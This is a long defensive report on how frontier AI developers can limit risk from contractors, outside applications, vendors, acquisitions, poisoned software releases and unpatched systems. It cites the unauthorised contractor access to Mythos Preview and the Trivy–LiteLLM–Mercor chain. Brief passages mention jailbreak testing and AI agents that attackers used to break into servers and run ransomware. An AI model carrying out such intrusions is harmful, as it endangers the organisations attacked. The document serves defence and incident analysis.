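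| | Press accounts, April 2026 | Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A Discord group, including a worker at a contractor that evaluates models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | A contractor's credentials and a guessed location; in Hackread's account, also shared accounts and API keys | A flaw that let the contractors obtain an API key |
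| Duration | From the day of the announcement, with regular use afterwards | Several weeks in all, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two |
| Discovery | A source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration | A tip from outside Anthropic |
| Response | Anthropic said it was investigating | Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day |
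| Limits of the intrusion | Anthropic had no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment | Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached core networks |

The two accounts probably describe the same incident, but the public evidence does not establish that. They agree on the month and the model, both involve contractors, and according to both, the discovery came from outside. The timing also fits, because Anthropic announced the model in April and Bloomberg reported the access on the 21st, which gave the group at most three weeks with it before the story appeared.

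The incident in the Risk Report and the Discord group's access differ mainly in how access was gained. They could still be the same incident, since a contractor might have obtained a key through the flaw and shared it with the group, and a journalist might describe someone who rates a model's answers as evaluating it. But contractors at two vendors could also have misused their access separately in the same month. The Next Web does not link the two incidents. Until Anthropic or an investigator does, it would be unsafe to combine their details, for instance by saying that the group had access for exactly two weeks.

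Anthropic's account is better evidence on duration and on what the contractors reached, because the company can examine its own records. But the company has an interest in showing that the damage was small, and there is no public independent investigation to compare its account with. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely and would worry more that someone had collected the model's answers to train a rival model.

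Anthropic responded quickly once an outsider reported the route, but by then it had been open for several weeks. Monitoring for dangerous requests might not have helped, because the Discord group stuck to simple tasks such as building websites to avoid Anthropic's notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Checking who was using which model, and from where, would have been more likely to expose the group.

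eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recommends addresses that outsiders cannot predict, along with least privilege and temporary access. Unpredictable addresses slow down guessing, but they appear in documents, software settings and messages, so they do not stay secret for long. If each contractor's account had permitted only the models in that person's assignment, a correct guess would have led to a refusal. This would have worked against the method in the press accounts. The flaw in the Risk Report might have let contractors create a key with wider permissions than their own, and the developer would then have had to find and fix the flaw itself.

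According to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. Lindner, a security specialist, told Fortune (2026) that each organisation Anthropic added made unauthorised access more likely. This is true if every partner receives the same access, but a developer can offset some of the added risk by giving each new partner less access.

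### Permissions granted to outside applications

Employees can create a partner relationship without telling anyone, by letting an outside application use their work account. The OAuth standard lets them do this without sharing a password. The employee approves the application once, and it receives a token that lets it do what the employee allowed, such as reading email or opening documents. An intruder who steals the token from the application's maker can do the same.

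An intruder used this route in 2026 to reach Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. The target was not an AI developer, but AI developers' employees connect outside tools to their accounts in the same way. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence:

1. In about February, malicious software infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, which makes AI analytics tools, and stole the employee's credentials. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox.
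2. In March, the intruder entered Context.ai's cloud systems and copied its users' OAuth tokens. One of them opened a Vercel employee's Google work account.
3. From that account the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems, by a method that Vercel has not disclosed.
4. There the intruder read settings that some customers had stored for their applications, including credentials for other services.
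5. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April.

Vercel let customers restrict access to a setting by marking it as sensitive, but this protection was off by default. The intruder apparently could not read the settings marked this way. Trend Micro notes that a project commonly has 10 to 30 such settings, sensitive or not, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. An AI developer that hosts even a minor internal tool on such a service should include those credentials in its inventory.

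Stolen tokens like the Vercel employee's keep working after a password change, and companies rarely review such tokens after first approving them. Context.ai detected and stopped the intrusion into its cloud systems in March, but the theft of the tokens came to light only during Vercel's investigation. An application's maker can therefore think it has dealt with a breach while its customers remain exposed.

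One Vercel customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, OpenAI warned him about a leaked API key that he said existed only at Vercel. This single account does not prove that Vercel knew about the breach at the time, but it is a reason for security staff to investigate such warnings promptly.

Trend Micro argues that companies should treat each authorised application as a vendor, with a review before approval, periodic renewal and monitoring for unusual use. An AI developer can block new applications by default and let a small team approve them. The team should look mainly at the permissions an application requests. For example, a calendar tool does not need to read every document in an employee's account, so the developer can refuse that permission or choose a different tool. Employees will have to wait for some tools, so the team needs enough staff to answer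 quickly.

### Data that partners already hold

Limiting a partner's access to the developer's systems does not protect data that the partner stores on its own systems. In November 2025, an intruder breached Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier, and took data about API customers. According to OpenAI's notice to those customers, the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation identifiers. OpenAI said that the breach had not exposed conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details.

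OpenAI could have reduced the risk of follow-up attacks on those customers by sending Mixpanel less data about them. A web analytics company can usually work with a random identifier in place of each customer's name and email address, while the developer keeps the table that matches identifiers to customers. A thief who stole the analytics data would then learn that an unknown person in a certain city had opened certain pages. The developer's staff would have a little more work whenever they needed to connect a statistic to a customer.

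### Impersonating a developer's staff

Attackers can also exploit the trust between a developer and its outside contacts without breaking into either. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a group it calls TA419, which it linked to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

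In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July it impersonated a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages it sent malicious files or tried to obtain passwords.

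The group approached fewer than ten people at think tanks, universities and law firms, and Stan's account includes no confirmed compromise. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about threats to model weights, but the same approach would work against a law firm that holds a developer's contracts or a university group that tests its models.

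A developer can require phishing-resistant login for accounts on its own systems but not for an outside expert's personal email, so it should share confidential documents through a folder it controls instead of sending them to that address. It can also give partners a contact who can confirm whether an unexpected request is genuine.

### Acquired companies and other affiliates

Affiliates often get more access than outside partners because people see them as part of the same company. After an acquisition, employees want shared chat, documents and code immediately, and connecting the two networks is the quickest way to provide them. If the acquired company already has an intruder or old, unmaintained systems, the connection exposes the buyer's network to them. The best-documented cases involve older technology companies.

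TalkTalk, a British internet provider, bought the UK operations of its competitor Tiscali in 2009. In October 2015 an attacker exploited a flaw in web pages that had come with the purchase and took the personal details of nearly 157,000 customers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined TalkTalk £400,000 the following year. It found that TalkTalk had not known the pages existed, and that a fix for the flaw in their database software had been available for more than three years.

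In July 2017, the antivirus company Avast bought Piriform, the maker of the computer-cleaning program CCleaner. Avast later found that intruders had entered Piriform's network in March. In August, the intruders added malicious code to a CCleaner release that more than two million people installed. A company that buys another can therefore acquire an active intruder, even if the buyer specializes in security.

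Buyers often cannot inspect a company's systems thoroughly before a sale closes, so the practical time to inspect them is after the purchase but before the two networks are connected. The developer can give the acquired company's employees developer-owned laptops and accounts on the first day, so they can work with their new colleagues while the old network stays separate. Specialists then list the acquired systems, look for signs of intruders, install missing updates and replace existing credentials. The developer connects only the services it decides to keep. For a joint venture, the separation should usually be permanent, because the other owner's staff will continue to have access to the venture's systems.

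### A worked example with five partners

The partners and numbers in this example are invented. For each partner, the last column shows the number of people with access multiplied by the number of the developer's systems or data stores they can reach.

| Partner | Access before | Access after | People × systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | 400 people share 20 accounts, which open the rating tool, a file store, a research wiki and two unreleased models | 250 people have their own accounts, which open only the rating tool and end with the project | 2,000 → 250 |
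| Safety evaluator | 12 people have permanent keys to four unreleased models | Six people can use one model and a results folder, from the evaluator's network, for six weeks | 48 → 12 |
| Usage-statistics vendor | 30 people can read a database of customers' names, email addresses and activity | The same 30 people can read the activity, with random identifiers in place of names and addresses | 30 → 30 |
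| Law firm | 15 people can open the contract store, company chat and staff records | Five people can open one case folder until the case closes | 45 → 5 |
| Acquired start-up | 60 people can reach ten office systems through a network link | 60 people with new laptops can reach two systems through a gateway until the inspection ends | 600 → 120 |

The total falls by about 85 per cent, from 2,723 to 417. Most of the reduction comes from the labelling contractor, where 150 of the 400 people had left or moved to other clients' work. The remaining labellers now need 250 accounts instead of the previous 20, so the developer will spend more time on administration.

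The total helps identify unnecessary access but is a poor measure of risk, because it gives a rating tool and an unreleased model equal weight. The statistics vendor's score does not change, although removing the names and addresses makes its data much less useful to a thief. The evaluator's score is only 12, but it includes the only outside access to an unreleased model. The number of outsiders who can use such a model falls from 412 to six, which matters more than the overall percentage. The developer should monitor those six accounts most closely.

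### How much access contractors need

Tight restrictions make some jobs harder to do well, as contractors and the teams that hire them often object. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack need the real model and time to experiment with it, and they may need its safeguards switched off. According to thezvi, the Risk Report shows that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. A developer that had offered the institute only a few prepared questions would probably have missed some of those weaknesses.

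There is a similar case for giving labellers broader access. Most of the people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Such conversations can show how a model handles a misunderstanding or a change of subject. In the worked example, the labelling contractor can no longer hold these conversations, and the developer would have to restore that ability through the rating tool if the project depended on it.

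These arguments justify access to a realistic model, but not shared accounts, permanent keys or missing records. Someone testing for dangerous answers may need the filters off, but on Anthropic's platforms the setting that turned them off also stopped the logging of suspicious exchanges, and it applied to everyone on those platforms. Anthropic could have turned the filters off only for named testers and kept the logs on.

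Restrictions take up working time. For example, if extra login steps took each of the 250 labellers ten minutes a week, the contractor would lose about 42 hours a week, a modest amount roughly equal to one full-time employee's work. Slow approvals are a bigger problem, because someone who has to wait two weeks for an account will be tempted to borrow a colleague's. Developers that want separate accounts therefore have to be able to issue them within a day or so.

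Monitoring is harder to reconcile with independent evaluation. A developer that reads every question an evaluator asks can learn the test and train the model to pass it. One compromise is to record who used the model, when and how much, but keep the text of the conversations sealed unless someone reports an incident. The developer would then be slower to notice a dishonest evaluator. It can reasonably accept that risk for six people it has vetted itself, but not for thousands it knows only through a vendor.

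## Checking the outside software and data that a developer relies on

Much of the software on a frontier developer's machines comes from outside, often from volunteers or small companies that have no contract with the developer. In a software supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software or an update so that its users install the attacker's code. Limits on partners' accounts do not prevent this, because the developer's own engineers install the code and the attacker does not need an account.

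### How outside code gets in

| Source of outside code | What it does | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Supply ready-made functions that engineers build into their own programs | During installation or whenever a program uses the library |
| Build tools | Test, scan and package the developer's own code | After each change to the code, often on a machine that holds credentials |
| Update channels | Deliver new versions of installed products | Automatically, often with administrator rights |
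| Dataset loaders | Convert a downloaded dataset into a form that training programs can read | When someone opens the dataset, which may include its own loading script |

Libraries usually depend on other libraries, so an engineer who installs one may bring in dozens that nobody at the company chose. LiteLLM is a free library that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models. According to its *Security Update* (2026), some users could have received poisoned versions of LiteLLM indirectly, for example, through tools for building AI agents.

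A single poisoned release reaches many companies because build systems fetch software automatically and often ask for the newest version. Python programmers get most of their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that one library, LiteLLM, is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, it would be installed about 258,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes that PyPI says the poisoned versions were available. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions and concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version available. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because one build system can download the same library many times a day.

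Attackers can also use one theft to prepare the next. Malicious code in a popular library copies credentials from the machines that install it, and some of those credentials belong to people who publish other software.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026 this happened twice in a row, and the second theft reached a supplier of several frontier developers. The chain began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's build automation in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at the same time. The attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the replacements, according to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy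 ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in automated builds, so that builds requesting an old version received the attackers' code. That code copied credentials and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security considered it plausible that a criminal group called TeamPCP was responsible, because the malicious code contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools, but warned that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators.

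Attackers used a poisoned version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system ran to scan its code, to obtain LiteLLM's credentials for publishing releases. They then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three causes: the build system did not fix which version of Trivy it used, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent publishing credentials, which the scanner could therefore read.

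| Poisoned software | First available (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, which runs Trivy in automated builds | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, which installs Trivy in automated builds | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) |

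Attackers almost certainly released the poisoned version of LiteLLM on 24 March. LiteLLM and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) both give that date, and Mercor, the next victim, says its own intrusion began the same day. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, which is probably a mix-up with a separate package, telnyx, that attackers poisoned that day, according to Datadog.

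PyPI's figure for how long the releases stayed up is more reliable than LiteLLM's, because PyPI runs the site and has its records. PyPI received the first warning 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, already longer than LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives a later time for the quarantine, 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. A company that checked its records for only the first 40 minutes after the upload could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM advised users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

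The malicious release was discovered partly by luck. According to Integrity360, a mistake in the malicious code crashed a system at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI. The attackers then used hijacked accounts to close the public warning about the release and flooded the discussion with automated comments.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the LiteLLM malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. PyPI had blocked the poisoned versions on 24 March, but this did not protect companies that had already installed them.

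Mercor (2026) said in June that the intrusion had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said that no employee data was affected and that the effect on customers' information was very limited, since many customers work on their own platforms. It did not say how many people or how much data the intrusion affected.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed a much larger theft of about 4 terabytes. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The gang reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's VPN. The LiteLLM malware might have collected that credential, but Mercor has not mentioned it in either statement.

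The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The samples are evidence that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they do not show how much. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claim.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A woman who sued Mercor alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, which would be less than 1 per cent of five million. Videos and identity documents take up a lot of space, so 3 terabytes of them could come from a small share of Mercor's experts.

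Mercor's customers had more reason to worry about their training methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the breach may have exposed how AI companies choose and label their data. Competitors could use these algorithmic insights. Mercor has not confirmed that any of this information leaked.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman confirmed the pause (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was not affected (Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). Anthropic declined to comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the extent of the breach. In June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, but it did not name them, so the statement does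 not establish that Meta has returned.

The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly used details from this breach.

### The defences, in order

The first defence is an inventory of every outside component, its version and the machines that run it. The inventory should include indirect dependencies and build tools, since the compromise of LiteLLM began with a scanner that was not part of its product. An inventory lets staff find affected machines quickly and replace the credentials on them, though it does not block an attack. Hartman, citing the security company Wiz, reports that TeamPCP began exploring victims' cloud systems within 24 hours of confirming that stolen credentials worked. A company that takes three days to find where it runs LiteLLM will therefore probably replace its credentials too late.

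Pinning means fixing each component to an exact version, so that a new release is installed only when someone chooses it. A secure pin also records the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. A version number alone would not have protected users of trivy-action, because the attackers had moved the version labels to malicious code.

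Pins have to cover indirect dependencies too. According to GitHub, some users had pinned trivy-action to a copy made before 9 April 2025. They received the genuine component, but it fetched setup-trivy without a pin, so it could bring in the malicious version. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package had fixed versions for its dependencies and was not affected by the attack.

Pinned versions eventually become outdated, so a developer also needs a rule for when to move to a new release. Waiting a few days gives other people time to find malicious code. Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy adopts changes from the free version after a delay and a review, and it never included the poisoned release. The delay worked, though Aqua Security also builds the commercial version on separate systems, which would have helped.

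Signed builds let users check where a release came from. A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. An attestation is a signed record of how the file was built or published. When attackers released poisoned versions of LiteLLM, users had no attestations to check because the project had not yet adopted the PyPI publishing method that supplies them. If it had, users who required an attestation from the project's normal release process could have rejected the poisoned versions, because the attackers bypassed that process.

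Signatures are weaker evidence when attackers control the release process, as they did with Trivy 0.69.4. GitHub's list of malicious files for that version includes a signature, so the version might have passed a simple signature check. GitHub therefore shows users how to check the signature's date as well. The genuine version 0.69.2 was signed on 1 March, before the attackers published anything. Users who built Trivy from its public source code were also safe, because the attackers had not added their code to the main copy.

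Build systems should not hold long-lived credentials. PyPI recommends replacing permanent publishing tokens, like the one in LiteLLM's build system, with a short-lived token created for each release. Malicious code that runs during the publishing step could still use the token before it expires, so testing and scanning need separate environments that never receive it. LiteLLM is now separating these steps. A frontier developer can use the same design to keep credentials for its research data and model weights away from build tools.

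The last defence is to process outside data in isolation, because opening a dataset can run code. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described such an attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July 2026, an intruder ran code on one of the company's machines with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

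Developers can open each dataset more safely on a temporary machine with no credentials and no route to internal systems or the internet. The machine converts the data into a plain format that cannot contain programs and passes on only the converted file. The system that created the machine then erases it. Developers can also refuse datasets that need their own loading script, although researchers will lose some useful data or have to write a loader themselves.

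### What would have stopped each stage

| Stage of the Mercor chain | Who could have stopped it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep their access to Trivy after 1 March | Trivy's team | Cancelling every old credential at once; short-lived release credentials |
| LiteLLM's build system runs the poisoned scanner | LiteLLM | A pin with a fingerprint, or a delay of one day |
| The scanner reads LiteLLM's publishing credentials | LiteLLM | A separate environment for scans, and no permanent credentials |
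| Mercor installs the poisoned LiteLLM | Mercor | A pin with a fingerprint, or a delay of one day; an attestation check, if LiteLLM had offered attestations |
| An intruder uses access gained through the malware | Mercor | Short-lived credentials; an inventory that allowed staff to find and replace exposed credentials the same day |

Mercor did not explain in its statements how the poisoned version reached its machines, so the ordinary automatic installation in the fourth row is an assumption. Processing outside data in isolation would not have helped at any stage, because the malicious code arrived as software.

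Mercor's customers controlled none of these defences. Even if Meta had pinned every library on its own machines, its data on Mercor's machines would still have been at risk. A frontier developer can require its data contractors to use pins and delays, as RAND's SL3 implies. It can also send them less information about its methods.

### How long to wait before installing a release

The poisoned releases in this chain were all gone within about 12 hours, so waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided them. PyPI uses three days as its example. Waiting seven days gives more protection against malicious code that takes longer to find, but it postpones urgent security fixes by the same amount. During that time, even amateurs may be able to exploit the flaws that those fixes would repair.

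In a hypothetical year, a developer's suppliers publish two poisoned releases, one withdrawn after three hours and the other after four days. They also publish fixes for three flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The developer's build system installs new releases as soon as its rule allows.

| Rule | Poisoned releases installed | Total days exposed after the three fixes appear |
|---|---|---|
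| Install immediately | 2 | 0 |
| Wait one day | 1 | 3 |
| Wait seven days | 0 | 21 |
| Wait seven days, but check urgent fixes and install them within a day | 0 | Up to 3 |

The last rule is better than a fixed seven-day wait as long as attackers cannot easily pass off a poisoned release as an urgent fix. Some automatic update tools already skip the waiting period for security updates, according to PyPI. A developer can add checks to that exception:

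1. Hold every new release for seven days, counted from when the developer's own download server first received that exact file.
2. Make an exception only when someone outside the project has reviewed a security advisory that says the installed version has a serious flaw and names the release that fixes it.
3. Have an engineer compare the fix with the installed version and run it on an isolated machine without credentials, watching for unexpected connections.
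4. If it passes, pin that exact file and install it within 24 hours, starting with the systems that outsiders can reach.
5. If it fails, or if nobody has reviewed the advisory yet, turn off the vulnerable feature or block access to it while the checks continue.

The first step uses the developer's own clock because the dates supplied with a release may be false. When the Trivy attackers replaced old versions, they copied the original dates, so the replacements appeared to be years old. The second step requires an outside reviewer because the people who poisoned LiteLLM also controlled its maintainers' accounts and could have announced an urgent fix in the project's name.

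The exception has to name an exact release because the newest one may be dangerous. After the Trivy attack, GitHub told users to run version 0.69.2 or 0.69.3, both older than the compromised versions. Anyone told to install the latest version on the evening of 22 March could have installed malicious code.

If each check takes an engineer six hours, checking three urgent fixes a year takes 18 hours, which is easily worth it. A developer with 200 such fixes a year would need 1,200 hours, and would have to limit the full check to systems that hold valuable assets or can be reached from the internet.

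Researchers scan new packages without putting them to use, so malicious code can be found even while developers wait to install a new release. Reports from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine of telnyx. The common objection that nobody will discover the code if everyone waits still has some weight, since FutureSearch found the problem in LiteLLM by running the release. A large developer can help by scanning new releases on isolated machines during its own waiting period.

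Delaying updates is also much less useful against patient attackers. In 2020, intruders hid code in updates to Orion, a network-management product from the US company SolarWinds. Customers began receiving the updates, which had genuine SolarWinds signatures, in March, and the security company FireEye discovered the code in December. Waiting seven days to install the updates would have made almost no difference. Customers who had blocked their Orion servers from connecting to the internet were much safer, because the hidden code could not contact the intruders for instructions.

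## Patching or replacing outdated systems before they are exploited

A developer that waits a few days before installing new releases can avoid many poisoned updates. Companies more often wait too long, leaving fixes uninstalled for weeks or months, usually without having decided to. Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Slow patching is a more likely explanation than attackers using AI to find new flaws, because the breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before that use of AI was widespread.

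### What attackers learn from a fix

A fix reveals the flaw because a skilled programmer can often compare the new version with the old one and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. The maker's notice narrows the search, because customers need to know which products are affected and how serious the problem is. Researchers then publish working demonstrations, called proofs of concept, which less skilled attackers can copy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one attacker in 2026 had an AI agent search the code-sharing site GitHub for demonstrations that had recently become popular.

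Google's researchers put the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The latest estimate, in Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026), is minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average a week before the fix came out.

A few zero-days that attackers used for months can sharply lower that average. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix is released and a tenth flaw 115 days before. The mean time from fix to exploitation is then minus seven days, even though nine of the ten fixes came out before the attacks. The negative average is a good reason to expose fewer systems to the internet, but it doesn't justify giving up on patching.

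Patching still helps after the first attacks, because more groups exploit a flaw once a fix is public. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released fixes in late July. Updating promptly protected owners against the later groups, unless an intruder had already got in.

Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw rose within a year from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

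### Why old systems survive at AI developers

Edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, connect a company's network to the internet. Restarting one disconnects everyone working through it, so administrators tend to delay updates. Attackers like these devices because ordinary monitoring software usually cannot run on them, which helped the spying tool BRICKSTORM stay hidden. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22 per cent of breaches that began with a software flaw, up from 3 per cent a year earlier, according to SecurityWeek. Owners had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the edge-device flaws in that study.

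Research clusters are hard to patch during a training run, which can occupy thousands of machines for weeks. The machines depend on one another so closely that restarting a few may stop them all. Researchers also have reason to resist updates mid-run because a new driver can slow the machines down or slightly change the results of their calculations.

AI tools change quickly, and researchers often install them within days of their release. Many were designed for one person's laptop or for a trusted internal network, so they may have weak login checks or none. A researcher who opens such a tool to the internet to share results with a colleague may forget about it once the project ends, and the security team cannot update it if they do not know it exists.

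Test systems outlast their purpose when someone creates an account or server for an experiment, gives it broad permissions to save time, and moves on to another job without removing it.

### The test account behind the Microsoft email intrusion

A group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard stole corporate email from the company through an account of this kind. The US and British governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023, the group began trying common passwords on many accounts, a technique known as password spraying. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.

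The account was of little value, but the intruders used it to take over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They used that application to create others, which they gave access to employees' mailboxes. They then read and copied emails of senior executives and of security and legal staff. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

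Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later. The company said then that it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed customers' systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems. Replacing the passwords and keys that employees had sent by email was therefore as important as closing the original account.

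No software update would have prevented this intrusion, because the weaknesses were a forgotten account and an application with too much access. A developer that inventories only its software versions would miss both. The intrusion was also a concern for OpenAI because Microsoft held the weights of OpenAI's unreleased models, but Microsoft has not reported that the intruders reached them.

Weak login and permission settings often go uncorrected for longer than software flaws. Only 23 per cent of the outside companies in Verizon's 2026 study had completely fixed missing multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took nearly eight months or longer to correct.

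### Attacks on AI tools

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on an attacker who used seven known flaws and directed an AI agent by text message. The attacker ran commands on 11 servers for Marimo, a notebook program in which researchers write and run Python code, and copied data from three Citrix gateways, according to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*. An intruder who controls a notebook server can usually read whatever the researcher's session can read, which may include datasets and cloud storage keys. The Marimo flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-39987, so a developer can check whether any of its notebooks run an affected version.

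The attackers in that campaign carried out the successful attacks by hand. The agent's attempt to exploit Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, failed. In another case, which the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, an AI agent broke in through an internet-facing AI orchestration tool, using a flaw that CISA had already listed as exploited and the owner had not fixed. Fidelis Security describes the case as the first known ransomware operation that an agent ran from entry to extortion.

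Some AI tools are dangerous even when they are fully up to date. Ray, which intruders exploited to mine cryptocurrency in 2024, had no login by default because its developers expected people to run it only on trusted networks. They disputed that this was a flaw. Version 2.52, released in November 2025, added a login based on a secret token, but administrators had to turn it on, so updating alone would have left an exposed server as open as before.

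### Finding, ranking and fixing flaws

The work has five steps:

1. Find every system, including test accounts, edge devices and tools that researchers installed themselves.
2. Rank each flaw by whether attackers already use it and whether they can reach the system.
3. Install the fix, and check whether someone got in first.
4. Isolate any system that has to wait.
5. Replace products that no longer receive fixes.

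The first step often fails without anyone noticing. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the example of a scanner that covers all 4,000 machines in an inventory while the network has 5,200 live addresses. The security team would report complete coverage while checking only 77 per cent of the network. To find the rest, a developer can compare the inventory with network scans, cloud bills and public logs of new website certificates. Attackers use the certificate logs too. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers monitored six of these logs for newly certified servers.

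For the second step, developers can borrow a method that the US government introduced on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Agencies have to answer four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
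- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

The answers determine a deadline of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The lowest-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to adopt similar rules.

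On one day in August 2026, CISA added six flaws to the catalogue and gave agencies three days to fix two of them and two weeks to fix the rest. One of the three-day flaws was a new one in an internet gateway. The other was in Microsoft's SQL Server database and dated from 2019, and one of the two-week flaws dated from 2015. A flaw can therefore become urgent years after its fix came out, so a developer needs to check new catalogue entries against its old systems as well as its recent ones.

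The catalogue contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it may not yet list a new flaw when a warning would be most useful. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, partly fills that gap. Each day it estimates the chance that someone will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. The score covers attacks anywhere in the world and does not consider whether a particular developer's system is exposed or what it holds, so the developer has to add that information itself.

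The next table applies these measures to five invented systems. The scores and deadlines are illustrations, and the deadlines are not CISA's.

| System | In CISA's catalogue? | Reachable from the internet? | EPSS | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | Yes | Yes | 90% | Collect evidence, patch within a day, and look for signs of entry |
| Researcher's notebook server | No | Yes | 60% | Take it off the internet today and patch within three days |
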